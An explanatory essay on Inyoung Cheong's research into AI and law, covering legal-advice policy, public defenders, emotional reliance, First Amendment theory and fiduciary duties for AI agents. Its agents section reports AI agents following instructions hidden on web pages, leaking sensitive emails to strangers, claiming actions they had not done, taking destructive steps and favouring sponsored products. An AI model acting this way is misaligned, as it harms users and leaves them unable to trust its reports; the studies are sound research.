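On 29 October 2025 OpenAI changed its usage policies to prohibit "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Users could still ask ChatGPT for legal advice as before, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's note *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, although the wording sounds like an instruction to refuse legal questions. Yona tested this in *OpenAI Amends Usage Policies To Include Human Review Requirement for Legal Advice* by requesting a contract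 between a writer and an agent. ChatGPT drafted one and recommended consulting a lawyer.

OpenAI's clause mainly shifted risk to users. Google and Anthropic also try to shift liability to users, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. OpenAI's word "tailored" draws roughly the same line between information and opinion as the workshop participants did. But the participants wanted the chatbot itself to respect that line, whereas the policy makes users responsible for it. There is no evidence that OpenAI based the clause on Cheong's study.

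Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, cites two studies that found apparently AI-written text in over 18% of court filings by people representing themselves. The share has risen every year since ChatGPT's release.

The *Nippon Life* case, pending in a federal court in Illinois in October 2026, concerns a woman who had settled a disability insurance claim. A year later she wanted to reopen it, but her attorney told her that the release she had signed ruled this out. The insurer is suing OpenAI, and the court has to consider whether AI-assisted legal briefs are the unauthorized practice of law and whether OpenAI is liable for them.

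One Illinois statute, from the mid-1800s, bars unlicensed people from practising law, and another, from 1917, bars corporations from providing legal services. Kalish thinks the second is the obvious fit for a chatbot company, but Nippon sued under the first. OpenAI could therefore win without the court deciding whether a company's chatbot may give legal advice. If OpenAI loses, AI companies will have a strong reason to make their chatbots more cautious, which would be hardest on people without a lawyer.

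### A survey of the public

The lawyers had concentrated on what could go wrong if a chatbot answered. Cheong, Kohno and others also asked what people would lose if an AI system were never built. Their survey, *Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), covered 295 people in the United States, recruited online from a range of ages and ethnic groups. Cheong was fourth of eight authors, although one version of the paper misspells her surname as "Chung".

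Participants imagined a technology like the chatbots of the time and a much more powerful one five to ten years later. They listed tasks that each could do and chose the task they thought AI would change most. They then described the benefits and harms of developing AI for that task, and of nobody developing it, and decided whether development should go ahead.

About 46% of the uses suggested for current technology concerned personal life, and only 5% concerned work. Overall, 83% of participants thought developers should build the use they had chosen. The harm they expected from not building it predicted their answers better than the benefits or harms they expected from building it. This supports asking the public what they would lose if chatbots stopped giving legal advice, though the survey did not ask about that.

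Another possible explanation for the result is that some participants who opposed their chosen use were expressing a general view of AI when they rated the harms. About 55% of those opponents thought that even the less powerful technology should not exist, compared with 14% of all participants. They also answered alone in about 25 minutes, so nobody could challenge their reasons as the lawyers had done in the workshops.

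### Experts testing their own rules

From January to April 2024, members of the team observed nine experts writing rules for a company's model in 19 workshops over 15 weeks. *Policy Prototyping for LLMs* (Feng, Cheong and colleagues, 2024), with Cheong second of four authors, named neither the company nor the field, but a later paper identified them as OpenAI and mental health. The experts never got to talk to a model that followed their rules, and one worried that a sensible rule "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". The group also spent a lot of time on wording.

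The paper proposed a different process called policy prototyping. A small group drafts a rough set of rules, immediately tries them on a model, discusses the results and revises the rules, using realistic conversations as examples. This costs more per person than an online survey, but the paper argued that live discussion produces fuller reasons and resolves some disagreements on the spot.

Feng, Kuo and colleagues turned the idea into software in *PolicyPad* (2025), which they presented at CHI 2026, a conference on human–computer interaction. Cheong, by then at Princeton, was the fourth of six authors. PolicyPad combines a shared document with a private panel in which each expert can test a model that follows the group's draft. If the group edits one of the model's answers, the software suggests a rule that would lead to answers like the edited one.

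The researchers tested PolicyPad with 12 legal and 10 mental health experts in eight groups. Each group spent 25 minutes writing rules in PolicyPad and 25 minutes in a simpler editor, which had a chatbot but no built-in example conversations or checklist for the rules. Of the rules written in PolicyPad, 40 (51.9%) were new, compared with 10 (18.2%) in the simpler editor. A rule counted as new if it added something to OpenAI's and Anthropic's published policies and the principles from Cheong's 2023 workshops. One legal group, for example, wanted the model to find out which jurisdiction a user was in before giving a full answer.

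New rules are not necessarily good ones, and experts from other groups rated the two sets of rules about equally. Novelty was also difficult to judge: the researchers used GPT-4.1 to filter out unoriginal rules, then two of them assessed the rest and agreed only moderately before discussing their differences. The comparison therefore suggests that PolicyPad helps people come up with more ideas, but the researchers did not test whether those ideas made a chatbot safer or more useful to the public.

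The lawyers still disagreed about whether a chatbot should suggest actions. A few of the votes at the 2023 workshops had also been for recommending actions, although Feng and colleagues say the legal experts there criticised such suggestions unanimously. One of the PolicyPad groups proposed that the model should answer "what can I do" questions and leave "what should I do" to a lawyer. All the groups' policies were rough drafts, and the researchers left turning them into finished rules for a real product to later work.

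## Princeton, 2024–2026: public defenders, emotional harm and AI agents

Cheong started at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy in 2024, according to her CV. Her host was Peter Henderson, who teaches in the university's computer science department and its school of public affairs. She had mostly studied chatbots that answer questions while at Washington, and at Princeton she also worked on AI agents, which plan steps and use tools to pursue a goal for a user.

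Consumer Reports, the US nonprofit best known for testing products, gave her a $55,000 fellowship for 2025–2026. Her task was to develop benchmarks for the duty of loyalty in AI systems, according to Consumer Reports' *Meet CR's 2025 Public Interest Tech Fellows* (2025). She built the benchmarks with two students, one at Princeton and one at Stanford. She spoke about them at a 2025 workshop, but her March 2026 CV lists no publication of the results.

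Cheong's position after Princeton is unclear. Her CV lists the post as ending in 2026 but gives no month. A later preprint by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (2026), lists Harvard Law School as her second affiliation without specifying whether her role there is a job, a fellowship or a visiting position.

### What public defenders want from AI

Poor defendants in serious American criminal cases have a constitutional right to a lawyer, but their lawyers often have far too many cases. Some public defenders in Louisiana have had as many as 1,000 clients. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked defenders which parts of the job they would hand to AI.

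The team held 14 interviews with 17 people between March 2025 and March 2026. Sixteen were current or former public defenders, six of whom had become law professors, and one was an investigator. Recruitment was hard, even though the researchers contacted more than 150 attorneys directly. Many offices forbid staff to accept payment for interviews, and only one federal office arranged any. The participants may therefore have been more interested in AI, or less busy, than most defenders.

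The researchers expected to talk mainly about legal research, where AI's best-known failure is inventing citations. One tracker had counted 1,345 such incidents in court by April 2026. But many participants said research and writing took up a fairly small part of their time, and they wanted help with evidence.

| Area of work | Help that some participants wanted or used | Limits they saw |
|---|---|---|
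| Evidence | Transcripts, summaries, finding a moment in a video, removing duplicates | Someone must check the original |
| Legal research and writing | Comparing states' laws, learning some unfamiliar science, editing | Tools cite real cases for things they do not say |
| Client communication | Putting letters into plain language | Clients confide in people, not software |
| Courtroom work | Preparing cross-examination | Nobody can stop mid-argument to check an answer |
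| Strategy | Listing the pros and cons of an option | The choice depends on the client's wishes and on local judges and prosecutors |

Sixteen of the 17 were eager to use AI on evidence. One wanted to find the moment a warehouse door opens in six hours of video without watching it all. Another had a case with over 100,000 records, many of them duplicates.

Most participants had still never used AI for work. Some could not afford it. One attorney who takes public defence cases privately did not even have a subscription to Westlaw, a standard legal database. Some offices restricted AI, and nine participants had found its results poor. All the participants worried about confidentiality. Prosecutors sometimes hand over unredacted bank records or the names of informants only if the defence agrees not to put them into an AI system, which rules out even AI transcription.

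Cheong and colleagues recommend open models that run on a defender office's own computers. This would keep the evidence in the office, and the law would probably protect the records as a lawyer's work product. A member of the public who runs a chatbot at home is unlikely to get that protection. An agreement that bans AI outright would still rule out local models, and the researchers did not test whether these models are good enough.

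Checking the results is a harder problem. All the participants insisted on human verification, but verifying an AI system's work on 200 hours of video could take as long as watching it. Some would search a transcript for a keyword and then play that part of the recording. This catches words that the software got wrong, but not a remark it left out, which might have been the client's alibi. Still, defenders often cannot get through all their recordings, so without AI some video may go unwatched.

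### The cost of admitting AI help

Some judges now require lawyers to disclose their use of AI. *Penalizing Transparency?*, which Cheong wrote with nine co-authors and lists as a 2025 workshop paper, studies how such disclosure can hurt a writer. The researchers showed the same human-written news article to 1,970 people and 2,520 LLM raters, varying the author's apparent race and gender and whether a note disclosed AI assistance.

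Both people and models rated the article lower when the note disclosed AI help. Only the models' ratings also depended on the author's apparent race and gender. The models favoured women and Black authors, but only when the note did not disclose AI help. The experiment used a single article, so the penalty might differ for a legal brief or a job application.

### Emotional reliance on chatbots

In 2025 Cheong, Henderson and two colleagues ran a tutorial on people's attachment to chatbots at a workshop of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety research group at Berkeley. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, some users mourned the older model as a friend or a mother. *Emotional Reliance on AI*, by Cheong, Chen and colleagues, describes how the 13 researchers who attended viewed such attachments.

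Slightly more than half thought this was not fundamentally new, since lonely people already depended on games and social media. Others replied that a chatbot adapts to its user and seems to return affection, which a celebrity or a fictional character cannot do. One pointed out that a company can shut the chatbot down at any time.

The group then sorted the features that encourage attachment into those to keep, those to turn off and those they were unsure about. They marked only a few as clear risks, notably flattery and making the chatbot seem human. Some participants still thought users should be free to choose an emotionally responsive chatbot.

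The organisers were more worried. People learn empathy partly by noticing when friends get tired or hurt, and someone who mostly talks to a chatbot that never takes offence might lose that habit. This is plausible, but the tutorial collected opinions and did not measure anyone's empathy.

### A First Amendment for listeners

Cheong turned these worries into a constitutional argument, which she presented in Paris in February 2025 and published as *Conversational AI and Human-Centered First Amendment* (Cheong, 2026). An earlier title referred to "epistemic and emotional harms". Epistemic harm affects how people form beliefs, such as when a chatbot manipulates them or gradually weakens their ability to think for themselves. Emotional harm includes exploiting a user's loneliness or attachment.

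According to Princeton CITP's *Balancing Free Speech & Safety* (2025), she still doubted that lawsuits would be enough, because foreseeability and causation are hard to prove. As for regulation, the EU bans online platforms from designing their services to manipulate users, but an American company could challenge such a rule as a restriction on its own speech.

Cheong answers that the First Amendment also protects listeners. In *Island Trees v. Pico* (1982), the Supreme Court considered students' right to receive information from a school library. The Court has also protected "captive" audiences, who cannot escape a speaker. Cheong argues that the Court usually gives rights to schools, libraries or the media because doing so serves the people who depend on them.

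Cheong asked in her 2023 article on algorithms whether a system expresses its maker's views, and she now also considers what kind of institution the maker is. She distinguishes institutions that exist to promote convictions, communities whose members choose one another, and institutions that manage discussion without a particular viewpoint. A church would presumably belong to the first group and a private club to the second. She puts most chatbot companies in the third and concludes that rules requiring them to be transparent and reduce harm do not burden their freedom of expression.

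The precedents are too weak to support this conclusion. No opinion in *Pico* won a majority, and a chatbot user can close the window, which makes "captive" hard to justify even if only about seven companies dominate the market. Her third category is also unstable, because an AI company that trains its model on a published list of values could say that it has a viewpoint after all. Cheong criticises rival theories because companies could redescribe their safety measures as editorial choices, but her own theory seems to have a similar weakness.

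Free speech advocates have a more basic objection. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that most current proposals, including bans on AI companions for minors, restrict speech because of its content and would fail strict scrutiny. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) warns that if chatbot output had no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. EFF also relies on users' right to receive information. Cheong's principle can therefore be used to argue against her position, because a rule meant to protect listeners from manipulation may also keep them from speech they want to hear.

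This objection is stronger against rules that let officials decide which ideas are manipulative than against a rule that makes a company explain how its chatbot works. Cheong also leaves companies more protection than Salib does in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), which places AI output in less protected categories of First Amendment law.

### When software acts for someone

An AI agent raises a different problem from a persuasive chatbot because it can spend a user's money or make promises in the user's name. Agency law has long governed people who do this for others. One person, the principal, asks another, the agent, to act on their behalf, and the agent agrees while the principal keeps the right to control the work. The agent's authorized actions then have legal consequences for the principal.

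The arrangement is risky for the Principal, who often cannot supervise the Agent or judge its work. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) compares the Principal to a patient who has to rely on a doctor's knowledge. The law addresses this risk by imposing fiduciary duties, which require the Agent to put the Principal's interests first.

Legal scholars had already proposed similar duties for online platforms, but a platform serves millions of users with conflicting interests and rarely carries out a task for any one of them. Cheong and colleagues argue that the comparison still fails for AI agents, although these do carry out tasks for individual users and so look like a better fit. They capitalize "Agent" for the legal role and write "AI agent" for the software.

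One reason is that too many parties control the software. One company trains the model, another may host it, and a third adds instructions and tools. The user writes only the prompt and usually cannot see the rest. Agency law can handle long chains of people, but it treats each link as one Principal and one Agent.

### Booking a flight

Cheong and colleagues discuss four duties that an AI agent might fail to meet. In their example, a user asks the agent to book a flight home that arrives before a daughter's recital, and to move a dentist appointment if it conflicts.

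The duty of loyalty requires an Agent to act only for the Principal. An AI agent might book a $450 flight instead of an equally suitable $425 one because its developer has a deal with the airline. A human travel agent who secretly did this for a commission would breach the duty. The software gains nothing, but the user still pays $25 more and may never find out. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 test of 23 language models by Wu and colleagues, in which most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.

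Outsiders can also divert the agent. It processes web pages and its user's requests in the same way, so an instruction hidden on a travel site may work as if the user had typed it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Shapira and colleagues, describes AI agents that disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive data after someone other than the owner made a request and called it urgent.

Disclosure means telling the Principal what they would want to know. The AI agent might report that it has moved the dentist appointment when it has only drafted the email. Shapira and colleagues saw a similar mistake when an agent said it had deleted some names that were still in its working context. The user also cannot rely on the agent's account of why it chose a flight, because a model's stated reasoning may not match how it reached its answer. The price of the work is hard to predict too. In one study of coding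 agents, the amount of text a model processed for the same task varied by up to 30 times between runs.

Under the duty of care, a court considers whether the Agent was as competent as others in the same role. It can ask what a reasonable travel agent would have done about a tight connection, but there is no profession of AI agents to supply that standard. Benchmarks rank models but don't set an acceptable level of competence. AI agents are also erratic. One reset a whole mail server to delete a single email, and an agent that books the right flight once may get the date wrong the next time.

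Obedience requires an AI agent to keep to a condition such as "before the recital" throughout a long search, and also to refuse unlawful instructions, such as forging a medical certificate to get a refund. Current models fail at both. The agent must also identify who is giving the instructions. Shapira and colleagues found that copying an owner's display name in a new channel was enough to gain administrator access, so a stranger might be able to cancel the flight.

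### Who answers for the mistake

If the user misses the recital, suing the software would be pointless. A travel agent may behave well partly to avoid losing money, clients or a licence, but software has none of these to lose. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, likewise doubts that fines or social disapproval could work on AI agents.

The user could sue a company, but it is unclear which one. The mistake might have come from the model, the developer's instructions or the airline's website, and the user cannot see the records that would show which. Employers normally have to pay for harm that employees cause within the scope of their jobs, but that test is based on human behaviour. For example, a trucking company may not be liable if its driver crashes while distracted by a personal phone call. An AI agent has no personal life, so it is hard to say when it has acted outside the scope of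 its job.

Cheong and colleagues propose that legislators divide duties among the companies involved, as US law does for investment advisers and the firms around them, and that courts presume fault when a company controls the evidence. They also propose that engineers build logs that record who shaped an agent's behaviour and when a company's rules overrode the user's wishes. They say developers should tell users plainly that an AI agent is not a fiduciary.

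The argument about control is stronger than the argument from poor performance. Human Agents also lose documents, forget instructions and take secret commissions, and they remain Agents even though they are liable for it. The authors acknowledge that models may improve, but a more capable model could still follow hidden instructions from its developer, perhaps more reliably.

Their advice to disclose also has a drawback. A notice saying "this is not a fiduciary" corrects a false impression, but it could help the company in court, as ChatGPT's warnings about mistakes helped OpenAI defeat a defamation claim. The notice needs to come with the proposed changes to liability, or users may learn only that they have no remedy.

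### Designing and testing for loyalty

In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) make more practical use of agency law. They agree that software is not a human Agent and cannot face the same penalties, but they treat the law as a guide to what engineers should build. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. An agent that books the $450 flight could seem to meet all three aims, since the user gets to the recital within budget. Riedl and Desai would therefore add a fourth aim, loyalty to the user within the law.

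They would also add disclosure, but in a different sense from Cheong's. They want the airline or restaurant to know whom the agent represents, so that it can decide whether to do business. They are also more optimistic about existing safeguards, because a bank can often reverse a purchase that the user did not authorise, although this would only refund the fare and would not make up for the missed recital.

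Liu (2026) has since measured the loyalty of AI negotiators in *Faithful Delegates?*, testing them in 1,764 scenarios, such as refunds and private sales, against five duties drawn from agency law. The models breached at least one duty in 48% of the agreements they reached, with rates ranging from 18% to 96% across models. A single sentence revealing the user's limit could erase everything gained in the negotiation. Simple rule-based programs succeeded without breaching the main duties 92% of the time, so the test was not impossibly strict.

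Training can also help agents protect users' secrets. In *Loyal Agents* (2026), which cites an earlier version of Cheong's paper, Huang, Chen and colleagues had small models practise against another model that tried to infer the user's secrets from their replies. For one model, a severity-weighted measure of leaked information fell from 37% to under 6%, and task success rose slightly. GPT-5.5, without this training, scored 19% and revealed the user's budget in one rental negotiation. Training a small model on mathematics did not reliably make it more loyal.

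These results weaken the claim that AI agents cannot fulfil fiduciary duties, at least if fulfilling a duty means behaving as it requires. They do less to answer Cheong's point about control. Huang and colleagues tested agents against outsiders, so a model could do well on their tests and still follow its developer's hidden instruction to book the more expensive flight. Greenwood's *Loyal Agent Evals* (2026) comes closer to this problem by testing conflicts between an agent's incentives and its user's interests. Alex Pentland, one of Cheong's co-authors on the agents paper, leads the Stanford initiative that commissioned that work, but Greenwood is its only named author.
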